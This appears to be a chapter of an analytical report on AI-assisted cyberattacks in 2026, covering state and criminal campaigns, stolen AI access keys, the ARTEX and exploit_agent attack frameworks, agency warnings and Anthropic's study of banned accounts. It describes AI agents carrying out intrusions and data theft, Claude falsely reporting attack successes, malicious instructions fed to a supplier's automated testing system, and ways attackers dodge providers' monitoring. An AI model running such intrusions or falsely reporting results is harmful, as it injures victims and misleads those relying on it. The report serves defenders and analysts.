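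Microsoft's account is consistent with Anthropic's discovery that the attackers went through suppliers. Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the networks, but it noticed that many of the networks used the same equipment and management systems. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. Microsoft wrote that AI supported "a significant portion" of the group's operations but gave no percentage.

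AI probably helped the group do what it could already do, but faster and to more victims. Midnight Blizzard had been tricking people into approving false sign-ins since August 2024, and Microsoft did not consider the technique fundamentally new. In April 2026 Microsoft had disclosed a somewhat similar traffic-redirecting operation by another Russian group, Forest Blizzard. A state spy service could also have hired people to maintain its malware and sort stolen mail.

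### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates wanted data they could sell or use for extortion. They looked for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in software, and one French-speaking operator searched 1.8 million Android apps for them. Once inside a company, the operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data, and left it to study the systems and write the scripts. Anthropic thought the operators often did not understand the victims' systems.

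After breaching the provider with about 200 exposed customers, the operators copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can let an intruder into an account without a password. The tokens were for the cloud systems of more than 40 companies. The copying took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic did not say how many of the tokens the operators used, so the companies may not all be further victims.

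An attacker breached another software provider and took data from thousands of its customers. Operators also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, although Anthropic did not say how many they copied. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted.

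The number of exposed customers is a poor measure of how much AI helped the attackers, because one breach of a provider that holds 200 customers' data can expose all of them whether or not the intruder uses AI. Claude worked out unfamiliar login systems and built tools for copying data in bulk, which would otherwise have taken a specialist's time. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so AI probably made its affiliates faster rather than giving them a new kind of attack. Anthropic did not compare their speed with the group's earlier break-ins.

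### The search for zero-days

GTG-10007 used AI to look for new software flaws. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a government agency behind it.

The group's agents examined security products and network equipment around the clock. They read a program's code, suggested possible flaws, wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy of the program in the operators' lab. If the exploit failed, they revised it and tried again. The group also had 13 agents that collected public material, including American military documents, on a schedule.

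One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not be real, since Claude had reported false successes to GTG-1002 the year before. In separate research on a major security product, the operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in their own lab. The group also developed exploits for certain types of network equipment and tried to break into several governments' equipment of the same types. Anthropic does not report that any of those attempts worked, or that the products' makers have confirmed the flaws.

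The group's known intrusions were more ordinary. It took student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. According to Anthropic, the operators personally hacked only victims in China, so an automated workflow presumably collected the Southeast Asian records.

The uplift from AI was probably smaller than CyberScoop's account suggests. CyberScoop described two undergraduates as running the search for flaws, but Anthropic counted them among several operators, at least one of whom had worked in the industry. Even so, the group's agents continued this specialist work while the operators were away. If only a quarter of a dozen candidates proved usable, the group would have gained three zero-days in a month.

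### A hacktivist working alone

In spring 2026 the hacktivist GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. This person directed AI agents that looked for ways in, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The hacktivist got inside a third of the 42 targets and, Anthropic estimates, stole 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including lists of party donors and members.

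One theft, from a platform for managing political campaigns, yielded about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The hacktivist added the stolen data to tens of millions of rows from other sources, including earlier breaches, and built a search engine for the combined data. They then published services on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. This is a serious harm, but it would not meet OpenAI's or California's threshold, because both are based on deaths, injuries and money.

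The hacktivist also used an apparent zero-day in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Anthropic describes the flaw as previously undocumented, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic saw the hacktivist develop and debug the exploit with Claude, which is stronger evidence of AI use than the coding style Google relied on for the criminals' exploit in May. This evidence does not show whether the hacktivist or Claude found the flaw.

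AI probably made a large difference in this case, since one hacktivist attacked dozens of organisations and built a complicated search service. But the hacktivist had built a scanner for finding access keys, and may already have been a capable programmer. Political parties and think tanks also tend to have weaker defences than the large technology companies and governments that GTG-1002 attacked.

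### Why attackers steal access to AI

The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's AI keys. A key works like a password for software. If Marlow used Claude to answer customers' questions, its website would send a key with each request, and Anthropic would bill Marlow. A programmer might leave the key in a public copy of the website's code, where a thief could find it.

Marlow would then pay for the thief's computing. The thief would also be harder to spot, because Anthropic's records would show Marlow as the user, and the thief's requests would be mixed in with real customers' questions. If Anthropic blocked the key, the thief could switch to another. Anthropic adds that the keys are worth stealing for resale.

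A stolen key gives an attacker only partial cover, because the prompts still pass through the provider's service, where safeguards can block them and investigators can read them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a hijacked server avoids that monitoring but may have to use a less capable model.

Free computing matters most to attackers who run many agents. Most criminals can afford a chatbot subscription, but agents can send requests all day, which can cost far more. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes several cases investigated by Google and its incident response business, Mandiant. In one, an attacker with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million.

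This kind of theft predates the 2026 cases. In 2024 *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, by the security firm Sysdig, described thieves selling access to people whom AI companies had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries. Sysdig estimated that the theft could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day, and by 2026 Google and Mandiant were finding actual bills of that size.

By then, some thieves were breaking into companies while others pooled the stolen keys and sold access to them. Markovic reports that one resale service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, 龙's Chinese account of a Financial Times interview with Google's John Hultquist, reports that other sellers offered discounts of up to 97 per cent and that some promised free replacements for blocked accounts.

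Demand for stolen AI accounts seems to have grown faster than supply. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that their underground prices more than doubled in 2026. Attackers were also searching widely for unprotected AI services. Researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Because the servers were decoys, this figure does not measure how many companies lost anything.

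Buyers of stolen access could become victims too. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

### The attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model

GTG-50020 had broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or sale. It then obtained an AI supplier's keys for several companies' models by feeding malicious instructions to the supplier's automated testing system. It used those keys to keep attacking the supplier and unrelated targets at the supplier's expense.

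The group then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic does not say how many of them the group got into. The group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and Anthropic says all of them failed and the group never broke into Anthropic's own systems.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, and the company has an interest in showing that its unreleased models are secure. But it also disclosed an attempt that it could have kept secret. Anthropic has seen other groups seek restricted models through suppliers, outside evaluators and programmes for trusted users. An attacker may therefore be able to reach a model through an organisation that has access to it but weaker security than the developer.

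### Google's findings in September

Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's. It described an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of other parties' passwords and keys. The attacker planned, built and ran the theft in less than six hours, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

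SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the attacker built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Agents then ran the scans, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own systems. The attacker stole thousands of credentials, but one company can have hundreds of keys, so there may have been fewer victims than credentials.

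According to CyberInsider, Google's analysts thought the attack mattered for its speed and independence, not for any new hacking technique. AI probably helped most by building a working system within hours and keeping it running when something broke. Google also found a separate platform that had agents for reconnaissance and that organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

News accounts differ on how much autonomy Google had seen. SiliconANGLE reports that the company had not observed any fully autonomous attack pipelines used on real targets. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that Google had not seen AI find zero-days and exploit them against real targets from start to finish. The narrower version fits better with the six-hour campaign, much of which ran without a person. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published on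 16 November, went further and announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived.

Google also described a criminal group, TeamPCP, that attacked AI tools as well as ordinary software. It planted malicious code in packages that many programmers use, and some of that code targeted their AI coding assistants. The group sold what it stole or worked with ransomware and extortion gangs, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). A single malicious package can reach many companies at once, much as NotPetya did through a Ukrainian supplier, even if AI did not help write the code.

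### Has AI closed the gap between states and individuals?

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals, and that intent is now the main difference between them. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) attributes a similar warning to Google. The cases lend this some support. The hacktivist, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian spies all built custom tools and used agents to attack many organisations. Free frameworks such as PentAGI also gave some attackers much of the software they needed to coordinate agents. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk attackers from the rest.

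But states can use AI too. Suppose AI makes every hacker five times as productive. A lone hacker can then do the work of five people, and a state team of 20 can do the work of 100. The state still has 20 times the lone hacker's capacity. But the lone hacker is now more dangerous to a company that could withstand one unaided hacker, though not five.

The Russian group also had resources that the hacktivist apparently lacked. It had tools for breaking into phones, including iPhones, and access to the suppliers behind many hotels' Wi-Fi. It presumably had a government ready to use stolen drone designs. Anthropic's comparison with the teams needed a year earlier is its investigators' judgement, based on unusual cases.

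The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that AI let individuals and small groups do as much work as a team once did, at least against organisations with ordinary defences. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the result as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic largely agrees. It found that attackers relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that AI cut their costs but left the possible payoff from an attack largely unchanged.

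Lower costs can still create many new victims. Suppose an attack on a company like Marlow takes $10,000 of skilled work and brings in $6,000 on average, so a criminal would leave the company alone. If AI cut the cost to $3,000, the same attack would make a $3,000 profit, and so would attacks on thousands of similar companies. Total losses would rise even if the loss per attack stayed the same.

Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. The attackers in its hacking cases stole and exposed data, but Anthropic does not report that any of them shut down a victim's operations. Some may have been able to, since GTG-10007 showed that it could change a retailer's live systems and ShinyHunters affiliates had deep access to companies that many others depended on.

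## October to December 2026: free attack frameworks and unattended attacks

Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the hardest part of GTG-1002's 2025 operation was building the framework that coordinated its copies of Claude. By autumn 2026 an attacker could download such a framework for free. Spies and criminals used the most popular, ARTEX, against governments and companies around the world. In November Google reported a system that turned newly published software fixes into attacks without waiting for human approval.

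### How a framework runs an attack

CISA calls these programs agentic offensive frameworks. Many began as tools for penetration testing, which is hacking done with the owner's permission.

An operator gives the framework a goal in ordinary words, such as getting control of a company's cloud accounts. A planner, usually a language model instructed to manage the job, splits the goal into smaller tasks, which AI agents carry out with standard hacking tools. The planner reads the results and chooses the next tasks until the framework reaches the goal or the operator stops it. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that a framework can do this against many targets in parallel.

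The FBI described attacks that chain small configuration mistakes together (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Suppose someone aimed a framework at Marlow Cold Storage. One agent might find an old test website, left running with a programmer's password in its code. The planner would have other agents try that password on Marlow's other systems. If it opened a contractor's account, the next task would be to find out what the contractor could change. Together, these mistakes could lead to an administrator's account, though none would be serious alone.

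A human intruder could follow the same trail, but might overlook the test website or give up after the password had failed in five places. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to free frameworks that attackers combine with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

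Both choices make misuse harder for AI companies to see, so much of the evidence from autumn 2026 comes from victims' systems and servers that attackers left exposed.

### The spread of ARTEX

ARTEX was released in July 2026 as an open-source penetration testing tool, and the FBI says criminals and state actors were using it by August. The bureau lists ten affected sectors, including finance, defence, energy and healthcare (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). On 8 October, after security firms had linked ARTEX to state-aligned intrusions, its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub and said it would become closed source.

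The removal did little to stop the code from spreading, because anyone who already had it could publish it again. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, other users had made more than 6,900 forks (separate copies they can modify) of the translation, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

The best-known measure of ARTEX's spread is the security firm Intezer's count of its consoles, the web pages from which operators control the program. Each operator hosts their own console, and nearly every version displays the same small icon, so researchers can find the ones that are visible from the internet. Intezer counted 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November. About 90 per cent first appeared after the developer removed the code. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, compared with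 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

The removal may not have caused the surge. The English version and a series of reports about Chinese hackers using ARTEX came out in the same weeks, and they would have attracted both criminals and researchers who wanted to study it. The count is good evidence that removing the code failed to contain it, but weaker evidence that the removal increased its spread.

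The researchers counted 8,427 internet addresses, not attackers, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. An operator who moved every eight days between the removal and 24 November would appear about six times. The Hacker News also notes that many consoles belonged to researchers and to red teams, which test their own organisation's or a client's defences by attacking them.

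The count could also miss attackers, because a careful operator would hide the console from the internet and several people could share one. The number of consoles is weak evidence of the number of victims, since one console can direct attacks on hundreds of organisations while another is unused. About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week. That figure is a better estimate of how many were running at once, but it doesn't show what their owners were doing.

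In an earlier count, reported by Lake (2026) in *ARTEX* on 5 November, the internet-scanning company Censys detected 1,465 computers running exposed copies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of the copies were alongside other malicious tools. This may indicate malicious intent behind roughly 150 installations, though some of those could still belong to testers.

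Among the consoles in the later count with a readable title, about 80 per cent had a Chinese interface and 19 per cent an English one. The interface language shows which version people installed but not where they lived, so a French criminal who downloaded the original Chinese version would appear in the Chinese total.

### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise breach

The clearest account of ARTEX in a large intrusion is Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October. It attributes a breach involving ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise makes software that helps IT staff and contractors manage computers.

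The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, making 2,900 attempts a minute, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). A tenant is one organisation's area within a shared cloud service. If the agents had spread their attempts evenly, each organisation would have seen little more than one a minute. The company that runs the service could spot the campaign much more easily than any single customer.

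Storm-0940 also took over ConnectWise application identities, which are accounts that programs use to sign in without a person. If Marlow's IT contractor used such a program to manage Marlow's cloud accounts, an intruder who controlled its identity could get into those accounts without tricking the payroll clerk, and could also get into the accounts of the contractor's other customers. The attack reached many organisations through a supplier, as did NotPetya and the breaches by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

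In several successful attacks, Storm-0940 took less than three hours to go from first targeting an organisation to having privileged access, meaning powers like an administrator's. That is very fast but not unprecedented. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had also taken about three hours to get control of one victim's cloud systems, although they started with a stolen access token. The Storm-0940 figure covers only some of the group's successful attacks, so it may not be typical of the campaign.

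Most of the attempts failed, but Microsoft said the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations in a brief time" (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). The victims included governments, aerospace and defence companies, banks and energy firms. "Many" could cover a wide range. Success at only 2 per cent of the 2,250 tenants would have given the group access to 45 organisations.

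Storm-0940 had been active since 2021, so it already had hacking experience before it used ARTEX. Trying passwords on thousands of accounts doesn't require a language model. AI probably helped more after a login worked, when the agents had to make sense of an unfamiliar cloud system and find a way to gain greater privileges. The group used its access to look for more credentials and collect data, which fits espionage. The published reports do not describe any attempt to shut down the victims' operations, although privileged access can make that possible.

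### Vapor Panda, the European Commission and other targets

The security firm CrowdStrike connected ARTEX to an October campaign by Vapor Panda, another group based in China. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of them, according to The Hacker News.

That is a success rate of less than 5 per cent, if success means planting malware. The group may have stolen passwords or read data elsewhere without leaving malware behind. A low rate also matters less when attempts take little effort. If a team could attack 20 organisations by hand and succeed at two, a framework that let it attack 200 and succeed at nine would more than quadruple its victims, even though its success rate would fall from 10 to 4.5 per cent. Nobody has published a comparable Vapor Panda campaign without ARTEX, so it is unknown how much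 ARTEX helped.

According to Martin, ARTEX was also "reportedly" behind an October breach of the European Commission. The breach suggests that frameworks can endanger large public institutions as well as neglected small networks. But the attribution is second-hand, and we can learn little from it about what ARTEX did there, how much the attackers did themselves, or whether they could have got in without it.

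Attackers used other frameworks in real intrusions too. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used one called Cairn while breaching several Asian universities, and had allegedly discovered a zero-day with it (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). If so, the framework did more than speed up attacks on known flaws. Google saw attackers use Cairn and PentAGI against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. It also found a China-linked group building its own automated framework, probably for espionage, Otto reports.

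The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complicated attacks on many targets at once. That is plausible, since the operator can state a goal in words and let the agents choose the commands. But the best-documented campaigns came from state-linked groups, so they do not show what a novice could do with it. Criminals were also using ARTEX, and by 6 November Microsoft was warning that they were targeting the financial sector. Their results would be better evidence about novices if investigators could establish how skilled the criminals already were.

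### exploit_agent: from a published fix to an attack

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system with less human involvement. The group had found an exposed staging server, a computer where attackers keep tools and stolen files during an operation. The server hosted a framework called exploit_agent, which combined several AI agents with leading commercial models and locally run models.

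The system worked from patches, the updates that software makers publish to fix flaws. A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw in software that hasn't been updated. Skilled hackers have long done this by comparing software before and after a patch.

exploit_agent did this continuously for popular web applications, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*. When a maker announced a fix, the system compared the old and new code and looked for the flaw that the change had removed. It then drafted an exploit and ran it. No person had to read the code or approve the exploit first.

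This could leave organisations much less time to install updates. Suppose Marlow takes 14 days to install a fix on its website. If a specialist needs ten days to turn the fix into a working exploit, Marlow is at risk for four days. An automated system that needs only one day would put Marlow at risk for 13 days, more than three times as long.

The server held data stolen from victims, which is good evidence that its operator had broken into real systems. The data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for exploring victims' networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells (small programs that let an intruder control a hacked web server). One script removed other attackers' webshells, so the operator evidently expected to find websites that someone else had already hacked. This suggests that many of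 the intended victims had weak defences.

The stolen data doesn't show how many intrusions began with an AI-written exploit, and some could have begun with a guessed password. Neither Markovic nor Otto gives a number of victims or a success rate for the exploits. Google's finding that the system found flaws and attacked them automatically is therefore better supported than any estimate of the harm it did.

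The comments in the configuration file were in Russian, and Google did not name a group or a government. One comment described the operation as an "exploit_agent pilot", so Google may have found it during a trial. Even if so, the attack was real, because it was already collecting victims' data, but a trial may show little about how well the system would work at full scale.

### What "without a human in the loop" covers

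Google said that attackers had, for the first time, automated both finding flaws and using them in attacks "without a human in the loop". The quoted phrase describes the steps from finding a flaw to using it, and does not mean that nobody was responsible for the attack or that the system had formed its own aim.

| Part of the operation | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Building the framework and starting it | People, possibly with AI help |
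| Supplying access to the AI models | People; a file told the user where to put the access keys |
| Deciding which software and websites to attack | Probably people, at least in broad terms |
| Comparing code and finding the flaw | AI |
| Writing and launching the exploit | AI |
| Exploring networks and taking data | Scripts on the server could help; how much ran unattended is unclear |

Otto describes the case more broadly, as an attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. That may be accurate, but the details he gives support it best for discovery and exploitation. The Hacker News wrote in December that people had chosen the targets and overseen the runs in the campaigns documented up to then. The two descriptions differ partly because a person can choose a type of target in advance and then leave the system to decide when and how to attack.

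The change from GTG-1002 is still substantial. In 2025 a person had to approve the move from finding a flaw to attacking it, partly because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. With exploit_agent, the system could follow a failed exploit with another one without wasting a specialist's time. Reliability matters less when an attacker can retry this easily and doesn't mind being noticed.

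Unreliable exploits were common that autumn. After the makers of the web programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them, according to Otto. Defenders still lost time on them, because someone has to test an exploit to find out that it is harmless.

exploit_agent also started from flaws that the software makers had already fixed. Finding a zero-day is usually harder, because there is no patch to point to it. In September, by CyberInsider's account, Google had not yet seen AI find zero-days and exploit them against real targets from start to finish. exploit_agent did not cross that line, so an organisation that installed updates quickly enough would have been safe from the attacks it was built to make.

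Google called the case a critical inflection point and thought attackers were "highly likely" to keep using such frameworks worldwide. The prediction is reasonable, because attackers can easily copy the software and add new exploits. The single pilot Google described is not enough to show how common unattended attacks had become.

### Warnings from the NCSC, CISA and the FBI

Within two weeks, one British and two American agencies warned that attackers were using these frameworks on a large scale. The FBI had already issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, and its December notice extended the warning to similar tools.

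| | NCSC, 24 November | CISA, 30 November | FBI, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reported | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September | "Numerous incidents" across US government bodies and critical infrastructure | Worldwide campaigns since at least October, including against government and law enforcement |
| What AI changed | Speed, scale, persistence and cost | Speed, number of targets and variety of routes tried | Speed of decisions and retries; more automation |
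| Weaknesses attacked | None new | The same kinds as before | Small configuration mistakes, chained together |
| Total incidents | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The American agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. Skinner explains that the wording follows an executive order from the Trump administration. It does not mean that attackers had obtained a new kind of model.

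AI-run hacking began before the FBI's October date. The FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX to August, and Anthropic caught GTG-1002 using agents in September 2025. The October date refers to a set of campaigns across several sectors. The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers.

All three agencies found that AI was helping attackers do familiar things faster and to more organisations. The NCSC said the agents' tools offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get, but that the frameworks together contributed to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if the uplift comes from coordination. A password-guessing program gives a criminal one way to attack Marlow, whereas a framework can combine it with other programs, interpret the results and repeat the attack on a thousand other companies.

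The weaknesses were familiar, which is only partly reassuring. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned that attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated. A forgotten access key at Marlow might once have gone unnoticed for years because no skilled hacker would bother to look, but an agent can search thousands of small companies for such keys. The NCSC still thought that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, so the attacks also depended on organisations not having taken known precautions.

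The warnings don't include incident totals, so they can't show how much of the rise in attacks came from AI. CISA's "numerous" could mean dozens of incidents or hundreds, and Greig reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Counting AI attacks would be difficult anyway, because ARTEX runs on the attacker's server. An incident responder won't find a copy on the victim's computers and could mistake its work for that of ordinary scripts, or mistake ordinary scripts for ARTEX.

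Greig lists recent breaches at the US departments of Defense, the Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture alongside CISA's warning. CISA's alert does not link any of those breaches to an attack framework, though the timing makes it reasonable to suspect AI was involved. Skinner reports that several American agencies and Microsoft platforms had also suffered outages in the preceding weeks, and that officials blamed most of them on technical faults. Attributing every breach or outage that autumn to AI would repeat the mistake behind the withdrawn 80 per cent ransomware figure.

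Canadian officials said they had handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged cloud access in less than three hours. This is similar enough to Microsoft's account of Storm-0940 that the incidents may overlap, so the Canadian account is not necessarily independent evidence that many groups had reached that speed.

### Why the attacks are noisy, and why that may change

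Attack frameworks tend to be easy to notice because they try many things quickly. The FBI told defenders to look for sudden bursts of traffic, rapid retries after failed requests and several new accounts created within seconds. A person who broke into Marlow might spend a day reading before doing anything else. An agent might test hundreds of possible routes in that time, and every failed attempt can leave a record.

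According to Markovic, Google's analysts wrote that frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". That often suits a criminal with thousands of possible victims, because if 95 out of 100 companies notice and stop the attack, the criminal still gets into five. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for defenders, describes the resulting attacks as "machine-speed intrusions".

Noise also helps only if someone responds in time. If agents attacked Marlow at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and worked as fast as Storm-0940 at its fastest, they could have an administrator's powers before 5 a.m. An employee who read the alerts on Monday would be too late to stop the theft. Constantin reports that the FBI therefore wants systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected computers automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. With automatic containment, however, a false alarm could cut Marlow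 off from the software that controls its freezers.

Defenders also can't rely for long on recognising a particular framework. The security firm ReversingLabs analysed 184 versions of ARTEX that operators had built from 11 forks. It found agents changing how they identified themselves and replacing blocked internet addresses within minutes. Intrusions by different forks still share behaviour, such as unnaturally regular login attempts, so The Hacker News recommends watching for it instead of relying on lists of known addresses.

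Google and the NCSC both expect that future frameworks may be quieter. A human intruder who spreads an operation over several weeks has to keep returning to it, but an AI agent can wait using almost no resources. Spies would gain most from slower attacks, since they usually want to stay in a network unnoticed. The China-linked group that Google found building its own framework could design it to work this way.

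Slower attacks would give up some of the speed that made frameworks attractive. But an operator could run many slow operations in parallel and still reach more organisations than a human team could. Some may already be doing so. Investigators find noisy campaigns more easily, so the published cases from autumn 2026 give little evidence of how common quiet ones were.

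## What the numbers show: banned accounts, attack counts and losses

Published cases show what some attackers have done with AI, but not how common such attacks are or how much harm they cause beyond that of ordinary hacking. Figures for banned accounts, exploited flaws, breach reports and losses give a better indication of both, and several rose sharply in 2026. However, attack counts rarely distinguish attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and the largest set of cases with direct evidence of AI use covers only people whom one company caught.

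### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied all the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to classify, 832 in total. They classified the accounts with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

The ATT&CK catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's aim. One aim is "lateral movement", which means spreading from one computer to others in the same network, and the catalogue lists several ways to do it. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 aims.

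Most users wanted help preparing attacks. Claude helped 560 users (67 per cent) develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement. At Marlow Cold Storage, help with malware would give the attacker a program to run on the payroll clerk's laptop, while help with lateral movement would get the attacker from that laptop to the server that controls everyone's accounts. Lateral movement took 55 of the 100 hours in the earlier example, so few of these users were getting AI's help where it could save the most work.

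The other 778 users may still have broken into networks, and some could have spread through them by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic may also have banned some users while they were still writing malware, before they had broken into a network.

Eighty per cent of the users had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Since so few used Claude for lateral movement, most were evidently not having an agent run a whole intrusion and may have used Claude Code just to write code.

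### The risk score and GTG-1002

The three parts of Anthropic's risk score add up to a maximum of 100 points.

| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to help with the harm, and access through tools that can automate actions |
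| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of AI's part in the operation |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. A user who builds working malware but has no known victim might get 30 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding those points gives 58, while multiplying them gives zero. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that an additive score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

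Lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high score. The 54 users who did it with Claude averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scoring method probably explains part of this gap, because Anthropic says it gives the most weight to lateral movement and similar activities. Technical skill and the number of techniques predicted the rest of the score much less well. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts, but the ranking of users barely changed when the researchers left this grade out.

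GTG-1002, the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, scored 100, which requires full marks on all three parts. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk users used about as many and several low-risk users used more. The researchers attribute its score mainly to the way it chained techniques together, with Claude carrying out the steps.

Suppose two attackers use the same 30 techniques against Marlow. The first asks Claude for 30 separate scripts, runs a few of them and gets no further than the clerk's laptop. The second has Claude scan the network, use a password it finds there to open another system, and continue until it reaches the customer database. ATT&CK would list the same techniques for both, because it has no entry for an agent that runs the whole sequence. The risk score can distinguish them because the second attacker has automated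 more of the work and reached valuable data.

### How detection can change the results

The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier.

But they accept that better detection may have contributed, and it could produce a rise this large without any change in attackers' behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in each of two half-years, and 300 of them belong to the riskier group each time.

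| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier users caught | 120 of 300 (40%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Other users caught | 280 of 700 (40%) | 175 of 700 (25%) |
| Total caught | 400 | 415 |
| Riskier share of those caught | 30% | 58% |

Riskier users' share of bans would nearly double even though they still made up 30 per cent of abusers. The total number of bans would barely change, so it would not reveal what had happened. If Anthropic was equally good at catching both groups at first, it would need to become only about two and a half times as likely to catch a riskier user as any other abuser for the riskier share of bans to rise from 33 per cent to 56 per cent.

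Something like this may well have happened, because investigators have good reason to concentrate on the worst cases. An account used to attack a live network also tends to leave a more detailed record than one used to request a single script, which would make it more likely to qualify for the study. The cut-off between low and medium risk could exaggerate the change too. If a quarter of users were just below it, a rise of two or three points in their scores would move them all into the higher category.

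The changes in technique fit the move Anthropic describes, from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Looking up the accounts on a system became 8.9 per cent more common, and automated copying of data out of a network 6.2 per cent more common. Phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and the development of tools by 12 per cent. These changes are modest, however, and better detection of attackers inside networks would have changed the mix in the same way.

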